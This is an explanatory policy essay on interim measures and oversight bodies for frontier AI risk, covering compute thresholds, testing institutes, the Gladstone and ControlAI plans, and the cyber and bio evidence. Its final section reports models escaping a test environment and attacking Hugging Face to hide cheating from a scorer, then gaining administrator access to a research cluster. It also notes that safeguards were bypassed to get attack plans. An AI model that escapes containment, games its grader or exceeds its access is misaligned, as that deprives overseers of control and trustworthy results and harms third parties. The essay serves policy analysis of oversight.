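# Interim safeguards and oversight bodies as a government's first response to frontier AI risk

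## What interim measures and oversight bodies are

Interim measures for frontier AI are temporary rules or arrangements that a government adopts to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems while it prepares lasting law. These dangers include deliberate misuse, such as in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Governments consider temporary measures because a major statute can take years to pass and come into force, while the leading companies release new models every few months. Oversight bodies are public bodies that monitor frontier AI systems, some with legal powers and some without.

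### Frontier models and the stages of their life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The same model can write software, draft a contract and plan a laboratory experiment, so nobody can assess its risks from a single intended use. A model that counted as frontier in 2024 is ordinary by the standards of December 2026, so a rule that names particular models soon becomes outdated.

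A frontier AI model is a neural network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, feed the network huge quantities of text, images and other data, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly after each batch so that the network's predictions improve. This can take months on many thousands of specialised chips. Developers then use worked examples and graded attempts, in a phase called post-training, to turn the network into a useful assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, including a thief who has copied the file.

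Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the rate at which chips perform those operations. A cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a million seconds, about twelve days, performs 10²⁶ FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold rise. By then 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the GPT-4 figure, had become a common trigger for extra scrutiny. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, whereas they often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after release. This makes compute a useful proxy, although regulating by capability would be more direct. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or advances in training across many separate sites,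 would undermine much of the case for using it.

A government's first chance to intervene comes before training starts. A frontier run needs large amounts of chips and electricity, which are hard to hide, and Belfield thought in 2024 that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. The government can require notice of a planned run. It could later require a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators already prepare. In time, it could make the run conditional on approval. It would enforce these requirements through the supply of advanced chips, since a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough of them.

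During a training run, theft is a major concern. RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the security of AI developers from SL1 to SL5. When Belfield wrote, no company met SL3, the level at which a developer can probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A government can require a company to describe its defences, and auditors can check usage reports from large data centres for undeclared training runs.

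The next measure is testing, which the field calls evaluation. Company staff and outside specialists test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems, and whether it tends to evade human control. A government can demand the results or run its own tests. Britain does the latter through the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose scientists were evaluating the newest models in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI has no legal right to access the models, so it relies on companies to grant it access.

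Companies also use new models internally, on their own code and research, before releasing them. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this stage, when harm can already begin. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own initiative, acted outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

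A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it restrict the model or switch it off later, or it can publish the weights, after which no government order can recall the copies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the British House of Commons, lists irreversible release as a separate gap in the country's safeguards. It adds that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. A government's last good chance to intervene on an open-weight model is just before publication. With a hosted model, it can still act after release by requiring incident reports and ordering the company to fix the fault or withdraw the product.

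### What makes a measure interim

An interim measure is a safeguard that a government can adopt quickly, often under powers it already holds, and intends to replace with a lasting rule. It is meant to leave real choices open to the people who eventually write that rule. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a plan written for the US State Department to review, sets a horizon of one to three years for such safeguards, with lasting law for year four and after.

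The aim of keeping options open needs the most care, because a measure can preserve one party's options while reducing another's. A duty to give notice of a training run places little burden on a company and rules nothing out. A ban on the run preserves the government's choice about whether the model should exist, but the company may permanently lose ground to a foreign rival. Supporters of a strict measure therefore have to argue that the harm it prevents would be harder to undo than the delay it causes.

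Permanent regulation has no planned successor. The EU's AI Act, for example, stands until the Union's legislators amend or repeal it. A permanent rule can still change without being replaced. Belfield, for instance, expected compute thresholds to rise over time so that they would cover only a few systems.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can break without legal penalty. It is usually quicker to arrange than an interim rule, and companies can abandon it just as quickly. There may also be no plan to follow it with regulation. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that when the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with such companies instead of regulating them. In March, the White House (2026)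 had already urged Congress in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The accord therefore looks more like a substitute for regulation than a step toward it.

An interim measure is meant to make a major AI incident less likely, while crisis response begins once the damage has started. The British government, for example, is working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office explained that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies its departments know. An emergency order, which is a legally binding instruction to one company to restrict or shut down a particular system, involves both kinds of work, because officials would use it in a crisis but the power to issue it has to be created beforehand.

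### Four families of measure and four kinds of body

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. A regulator is an oversight body that can make binding rules and enforce them.

| Type | Name | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Reporting | Companies must give a public body stated information by a stated time |
| Measure | Review | Government testers examine a model before the developer releases it |
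| Measure | Orders to stop | An authority instructs one company to restrict or shut down a particular system |
| Measure | Pauses | An authority grants no new licences for a period, or a moratorium temporarily bans the activity |
| Body | Task force | Officials from several departments coordinate policy, usually with borrowed powers |
| Body | Institute | Scientists test models and advise, usually without power to compel |
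| Body | Board | A small panel of members investigates, advises or decides |
| Body | Agency | A standing regulator writes rules and enforces them with its own staff |

The strength of a measure depends on the body responsible for it. AISI can test a model and find it dangerous, but if the company's own assessment finds less risk, nothing in British law guarantees that the company will act, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高. It can also require a company to take a model off the market. One body thus covers reporting, review and orders to stop. Although the Office is part of the European Commission, it does much of the work of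 an agency.

### Two hard cases

China's main rules on AI that produces text and images, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect on 15 August 2023. They are a good test of the definition because their official English title includes the word "interim" but their text contains no end date.

A rule's title doesn't determine whether it is interim. A rule without an end date can still be interim if it specifies a condition for its own end, such as the passage of a particular statute, because everyone can then tell when it should end. If a rule has neither a date nor a condition, its end depends entirely on what its makers intend, and their intentions fade as officials and companies get used to the rule. It seems fairest to treat such a rule as permanent regulation unless a successor is visibly in preparation. There was some sign of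 a successor in China in 2024, when Belfield referred to a draft of a general AI law.

Legislators can also change the dates they set. The EU set a start date for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses, then postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Legislators can postpone a law's end date too, even if the law has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it.

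A government can create a permanent agency to run a temporary rule without much contradiction, because the agency can outlast the rule. Europe has already done something close to this, although the temporary element was leniency. Makers of general-purpose models came under the AI Act's duties on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office, a permanent body, began enforcing them when that year ended.

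The arrangement is useful because a standing body keeps its staff and their knowledge when the temporary rule lapses. But it also gives the staff a reason to want the rule renewed, which opponents of new agencies can reasonably worry about. American legislators may face the same question. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 for a permanent AI Safety Board inside the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If Congress gave such a board temporary rules to administer, the board would remain after the rules expired.

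### Where four governments stand in December 2026

The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments at federal level. A presidential task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is setting deadlines under the September accord. Six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The European Union has a permanent law, with penalties for makers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent these companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The United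 Kingdom has a well-regarded testing institute but no frontier AI statute. The closest is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which the government proposed an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill was still in Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and by September 2024 its leadership had also committed to founding an AI safety institute, Belfield noted.

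## The argument for stabilising first and legislating later

Governments have so far adopted safeguards piecemeal. Two groups outside government have written complete plans in which temporary safeguards come first and lasting institutions follow. One group wanted to steady AI development for a few years, while the other wanted to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, for two decades. Both groups rely on much the same argument.

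### The Gladstone plan

The US State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* from the company Gladstone AI, which delivered it in February 2024. Harris and colleagues worked on it for thirteen months and consulted more than two hundred people, including cloud providers, officials in three countries and contacts inside the leading AI companies. They organised their proposals into five "lines of effort".

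The president's administration would carry out the interim stage over one to three years. It would create an AI Observatory to keep officials up to date on the field and impose provisional, mandatory safety rules on developers of advanced systems. A task force from several departments would oversee those rules. Controls on the supply of advanced chips, including export controls, would keep the government's options open if the risks turned out differently than expected.

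Two further lines of effort would build up the government's abilities. Officials would receive training, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans for specific scenarios. The government would also pay for safety research and develop technical standards. From about the fourth year, Congress would take over and create a regulator called the Frontier AI Systems Administration, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. The last line of effort would write the same safeguards into international law and set up an international agency to check compliance.

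Harris and colleagues link the stages with the "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. Contingency planners work out how much warning they need, and the regulator then sets its compute tiers so that nobody can train such a system in less time. In the worked example, the target is for matching GPT-4 to take eighteen months under worst-case assumptions.

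The US government has since set up a body that resembles the plan's task force in bringing several departments together. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. But it works with voluntary commitments, whereas Harris and colleagues wanted mandatory rules. The plan also calls for a regulator to follow, which the White House has asked Congress not to create.

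### A Narrow Path

ControlAI, a British campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. In Phase 0, countries would immediately adopt laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1, international bodies would keep those restrictions from collapsing because of rivalry between states or rogue developers. The plan's purpose is Phase 2, in which scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to engineer powerful AI that stays under human control.

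Phase 0 is only partly interim. It has a planned successor, but Phase 0 needs new legislation almost everywhere, and it lasts twenty years, which is long enough for any arrangement to become permanent in practice.

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* sets four conditions. No AI may improve other AIs, none may be able to break out of its environment, none may be "unbounded" (meaning that nobody can show in advance what it won't do), and general intelligence must stay below a ceiling. The blogger starship006 (2024), in *Critique of The Narrow Path*, judged these conditions costly and the policies behind them likely to be unpopular. The ban on AIs improving AIs is especially awkward. ControlAI limited it to systems that developers produce through mathematical optimisation and exempted hand-written code, but developers use optimisation to make nearly every useful AI system today.

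Enforcement in China is a further weakness. The plan depends on national regulators being independent enough from politicians to shut down a training run. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials have reasons to protect companies that bring growth and prestige to their regions. China's civil nuclear industry offers a partial answer, because its regulators are no more independent but combine technical competence with international inspection. Even with similar arrangements for AI, China or the United States could still withdraw once it expected to gain more by leaving.

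ControlAI has turned the plan into a lobbying campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, which applies the same principles country by country. Its brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that can license developers and enforce the prohibitions. The group has briefed more than 150 lawmakers and won the support of over 100 British parliamentarians for binding rules, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

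Legislators in the United States and Britain have begun to propose their own bills to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). The ban would be permanent, and the department would have Cabinet rank (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill has the same goal as Phase 0 but no staging, because a permanent ban has no Phase 2.

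### Five premises

The argument common to both plans runs as follows:

1. Frontier AI could cause harm that is severe and irreversible.
2. That harm could arrive before ordinary lawmaking finishes.
3. Measures available now would lower the risk.
4. Waiting would cost more options than acting.
5. Governments and researchers would make use of the time gained.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who takes the danger seriously can still reject an interim stage, for example because they think governments regulate badly or that a rival would use the delay to pull ahead.

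### Severity, speed and the risk of bad rules

The evidence for severe harm is uneven. On misuse, Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards on all four. This shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but not how much such a plan adds to what a determined attacker could work out alone. On loss of control, the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 showed that models can act outside their test environment without being told to, though on a far smaller scale than the argument is concerned with.

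Sceptics can fairly call this argument thin. Harris and colleagues themselves described the degree and timing of the risk as highly uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objected to a proposed framework for frontier AI, arguing that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even a model's ability to help with biological and nuclear weapons.

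The usual reply, which is sound, is that precautions don't require proof. A precaution is justified if its burden is smaller than the harm multiplied by the reduction in the harm's probability, so even a slight reduction counts for a lot when the harm is a catastrophe. But this reasoning justifies light measures far more easily than burdensome ones. Weak evidence is enough to justify a duty to report large training runs, while a twenty-year prohibition needs much stronger evidence because it would also delay whatever good the forbidden systems could have done.

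American experience with cyber incidents supports the case for stabilising first, because legislation can take years to put into practice. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology noted, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. Frontier AI has changed dramatically in less time.

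The same case also supports the objection that a rule written quickly needs definitions as much as one written slowly. In the framework that the institute criticised, "severe risk" triggered testing, liability and whistleblower protection, but the drafters had not defined it. They left the measurements for a government testing centre to develop later with the companies it would be measuring. The best answer is to choose interim measures that can work without those definitions. For example, an official can check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP without deciding what loss of control means. Phase 0 can do this only in part, because its licences would rest largely on compute thresholds but its prohibitions require someone to judge what a system can do.

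Whether early measures would lower the risk depends heavily on how well governments write and run them. Legislators rarely pass a rule as drafted. Officials then apply it in unexpected ways, later governments extend it, and repeal is difficult. Large companies may also benefit from rules aimed at them, because they can afford compliance departments and help write the tests, while a new competitor can do neither. Strict rules may push AI development elsewhere. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore.

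Supporters reply that a narrow rule limits the damage, because most newcomers would be unaffected if it covered only the few companies able to afford a frontier training run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, adds that a domestic regulator can tell companies when to stop and when to proceed without controlling the technology itself. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and several manufacturers still compete. AI companies could likewise submit their safety cases to a neutral body without revealing their secrets to one another.

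That reply answers the fear of a monopoly better than the fear of incompetence. A temporary rule's mistakes expire with it, but officials have less time to avoid them. Who holds the new powers also matters. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, accepts that some AI risks are real matters of national security but wants solutions that spread power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. The interim stage of the Gladstone plan would do little to spread power in these ways, because the executive branch would run it without waiting for Congress.

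### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest defence of the claim that governments lose options by waiting. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that favours an international halt to frontier development. Barnett examines whether governments could still restrain AI and leaves aside whether they should. Barnett counts governments as keeping the option if they would be able to impose sufficient restrictions once they judged further frontier development unacceptably risky.

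Barnett takes a conceptual approach, describing a system of restraint and then looking for developments that would break it. In that system, states forbid training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip. They also restrict research that would make the threshold useless, and they verify one another's compliance. Barnett finds fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint, sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

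| Group | What could happen | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Existing chips or new production become impossible to track | With difficulty |
| Hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Yes |
| Training thresholds | Training spreads across many small sites, or limits on research fail | With difficulty |
| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving, or a more efficient kind of AI appears | Almost impossible |
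| Dangerous models | A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can survive without human help | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or power spreads among more states | With difficulty |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, or nobody enforces the rules | Yes |

Creating a dangerous model is hard to reverse because a finished model is much easier to hide than the training that produced it. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but the finished model runs on a handful. The weights of the largest open models fill only about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of a laptop's disk. Developers also routinely make many copies during training. Even if a government deleted every copy, it could not prove to a rival that none had survived.

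Better algorithms weaken the threshold more gradually. Barnett reports estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between three and sixty each year. At the slow rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is still a very large run. At the fast rate, it would need about 5 × 10²⁰, less than OpenAI used for GPT-2. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters, and eventually the system would become either useless or intolerably intrusive.

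The losses also grow over time. Chips that nobody can track become more dangerous as algorithms improve, because each hidden cluster can then train a more capable model.

Barnett concludes that nobody will see the point of no return coming, because no one knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early and recommends five measures that stop well short of a halt: tracking AI hardware, keeping chip-making concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, tracking what AI systems can do, and starting diplomacy with China. Tracking capabilities would include mandatory reports on dangerous abilities and incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

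The paper makes a good case that governments can lose some options by waiting, but it offers no probabilities, and the reversibility ratings are one researcher's judgement. Five of the fifteen pathways are almost impossible to reverse, and all five concern better algorithms or dangerous models, yet the recommendations deal mainly with chips and diplomacy. They would help a government notice a dangerous model sooner, but they wouldn't slow the algorithms or stop a company from training the model. These measures may therefore preserve a government's means of restricting AI while algorithms and models advance to the point where restrictions no longer serve their purpose. The option at stake, comprehensive monitoring, is also demanding, and Barnett concedes that it matters less to a government that would be content with liability law or company reports.

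### The race with China

Acting early can also remove options. If the United States restrains its companies and China doesn't, America may lose a lead it cannot recover, and a government with fewer scruples may end up with the most powerful technology. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that excessive regulation could damage innovation and competitiveness. Carlsmith goes further and faults some AI safety advocates for refusing to admit the trade-off. An international agreement could also make the leader lose its advantage, by giving the others time to catch up or by requiring it to share technical secrets with inspectors.

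Only some interim measures slow companies down, which partly answers the objection. A reporting duty hardly slows them, and better protection against theft helps the leading country, since a rival that can steal a model's weights does not need to win the race. The objection still applies to rules that stop companies from taking risks that others will take.

Carlsmith also questions whether the race is inevitable. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both hold back. You should race if your rival is racing, but if your rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. These incentives differ from those of a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe the race, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

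Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a world under its own leadership at 1, and the more evenly shared world that follows if both sides wait at *s*. Racing against a rival that waits is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.9 × *s*. Waiting is therefore better whenever *s* is above about 0.56, so a country can strongly prefer its own leadership and still have reason to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate. Assuming that China will race can therefore help cause the race.

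The figures are only illustrative, and the result depends on both governments believing in the danger. Carlsmith recognises that a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will race regardless. For similar reasons, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes deterrence between rival powers, dismisses a voluntary moratorium as "more an aspiration than a viable plan". Its argument also counts against an all-out American project to build superintelligence first, because China would be unlikely to wait for the result. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a similar national project as one of the main alternatives to the halt that MIRI prefers.

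The competitiveness objection is therefore strong against a unilateral ban but weak against measures that mainly produce information or prevent theft. It is also a reason to begin diplomacy during the interim stage, as in the Gladstone plan.

### What the time is for

A delay only postpones the danger if nobody does useful work in the meantime. To avoid this, Harris and colleagues would start research, training and contingency planning alongside the interim rules, so that the future regulator inherits staff and standards. Phase 0 is more open to this objection because most of the scientific work that would justify the wait comes two phases later.

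Carlsmith's main answer is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Human researchers are few and slow, so Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the work. Researchers would therefore need access to capable models and plenty of chips under any restraint, and a rule that stopped all AI work would also stop the research it was meant to make time for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people at present levels of intelligence can solve the problem, and would use the time to enhance human intelligence instead. Carlsmith expects most versions of that to take more than a decade.

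Governments may not have a decade. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, they would need only about seven and fourteen months. These efficiency gains would probably slow if a pause also cut the chips and staff available for experiments. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could keep rogue developers from catching up for at least a few years by controlling compute, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research.

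Even a successful delay has a downside, because people will die in the meantime of causes that safe superintelligence might cure. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, the reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe needed to justify another year of waiting is somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks delay could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now alive, also favours a delay of a few years at most.

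These sums are based on governments starting and stopping the delay sensibly. Carlsmith's greatest worry is that strong international restraint would concentrate power, for instance by merging all advanced development into one project or leaving one country to police the rest. Carlsmith therefore prefers repeated checks to a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, with a real chance of approval, and officials would keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks. Such a system could begin with the modest tools of an interim stage. Carlsmith uses the phrase "building the brakes" for this approach, in which governments acquire the ability to slow down before they know whether they will need it, while technical safety research continues.

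## The dangers: weaponisation and reckless development

Weaponisation is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Reckless development is building or deploying AI while disregarding a known risk of severe harm, often to keep up with rivals. A reckless developer does not have to intend the harm, and may sincerely hope that it never happens.

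A reckless developer knows about a risk and takes it anyway. A negligent developer should have foreseen the risk but didn't, and an unlucky one had no reason to foresee it. Better information can correct negligence, but a reckless developer already has the information, so changing its behaviour takes a stronger incentive or an order.

Harris and colleagues used a slightly different division, naming weaponisation and loss of control as the two catastrophic risks. Loss of control can result from reckless development, though it could also happen to a careful developer. A government can regulate the conduct that makes such an accident more likely, but forbidding the accident itself would be little use because nobody chooses it.

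The two dangers combine when a company's security is weak. Harris and colleagues feared that competition would push companies to neglect security, and that someone would then steal a model and use it against the United States. That harm would require both a reckless developer and a malicious thief.

### From cause to harm

Weaponisation takes roughly five steps, and interim measures can interrupt the first four:

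1. A developer trains a model with a dangerous ability. A licensing pause could prevent this at home, and chip export controls could delay it abroad.
2. Someone who intends harm gets access by opening an account, downloading published weights or stealing them. A reporting duty could expose weak security, and a review could persuade the developer not to publish.
3. The attacker gets round the model's safeguards. Reviewers can look for such weaknesses before release.
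4. The model provides help that the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere. If the company hosts the model, it can notice and report the misuse, and an emergency order can cut off access.
5. The attacker strikes. By now the work falls to the police, hospitals and computer security teams.

Reckless development starts inside the company:

1. Managers expect a rival to overtake them, so they shorten testing or put off security work. A pause that covered every rival would relieve the pressure.
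2. Staff notice a warning sign, such as a model evading a restriction. A reporting duty would carry the news outside the company.
3. The company continues anyway. Reviewers could object to a release, and an emergency order could stop the work.
4. The model causes harm, either by acting on its own or by helping a malicious customer. Prompt incident reports and an order to shut it down could limit the damage.

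The table sets these dangers against the measures. "Gap" marks a place where a measure fails.

| Danger | Reporting | Review before release | Orders to stop | Pauses | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation of a hosted model | Reveals misuse | Tests the safeguards | Cut off access | Delay stronger models | Gap: customers need no chips |
| Weaponisation of a stolen model | Reveals weak security | Gap: theft can come first | Gap: the thief has a copy | Delay stronger models | Limit a foreign thief's chips |
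| Weaponisation of open weights | Gives warning, if due before publication | Last chance to object | Gap: too late after publication | Delay publication, if they cover it | Limit large-scale use abroad |
| Reckless release of a product | Reveals known risks | Catches some faults | Withdraw a hosted model | Ease the race | Gap: domestic chips |
| Reckless use inside a company | Works if the duty covers internal models | Gap: no release to review | Work if officials hear in time | Work if they cover training | Gap: domestic chips |
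| Either danger from a foreign developer | Gap, unless it sells here or cooperates | Gap, unless it sells here or cooperates | Bar sales, but not use abroad | Gap: no force abroad | Slow its training |

### Evidence on cyberattacks

Evaluators know most about cyberattacks because they can stage them against simulated targets. AISI, the British testing institute, gives models hacking exercises and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates the length, in expert time, of the exercises that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by February 2026 this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated the doubling time at eight months.

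Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. They succeeded so often on the longest exercises that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for the strongest models are rough.

AISI also runs longer tests called cyber ranges. In one, *The Last Ones*, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about twenty hours. Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. But the models began with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. AISI acknowledges that it can't tell from such results how the models would fare against a well-defended system.

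Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed, hosted models in cyber capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights and run the model unobserved.

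In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of *The Last Ones* on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 completed *The Last Ones* once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later published the weights. The table's gaps for open weights and foreign developers apply to this model.

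Attackers have also used AI outside the laboratory. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attacker used Claude to automate 80–90% of the operations. Espionage falls short of mass harm, but an attacker could use much the same abilities against a hospital or a power grid.

### Evidence on biological weapons

The evidence on biological risks is harder to interpret. Models have the relevant knowledge. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, noted that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

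The research group Active Site worked with METR to test whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

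*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. AI may have helped with one of the tasks, growing cells. Among people who stayed for the full study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at it, compared with 63% of those without.

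*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, found a much larger effect when the work was done on a computer. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Only 57 people took part, and none had to do laboratory work.

The two results are compatible. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes lack of skill as often a bigger barrier than lack of knowledge for an untrained person. A chatbot can supply knowledge more easily than practice. This is reassuring about beginners, but much less so about trained biologists, who already have the skill and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge. The laboratory trial also tested models that are now well over a year old.

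Developers of open-weight biological models can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this was an effective safeguard for models that work with proteins, although further training might undo it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It had tried to keep the models off the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 9 and 13 July. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release, so even strict pre-release review would have missed it.

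OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 700 agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). No person had directed them to do so. The agents had already found a way to cheat on the test and broke in mainly to learn how to hide the cheating from the automatic scorer. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for that kind of cheating.

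Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the damage as access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had also used four accounts on four other services. Later in July, the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

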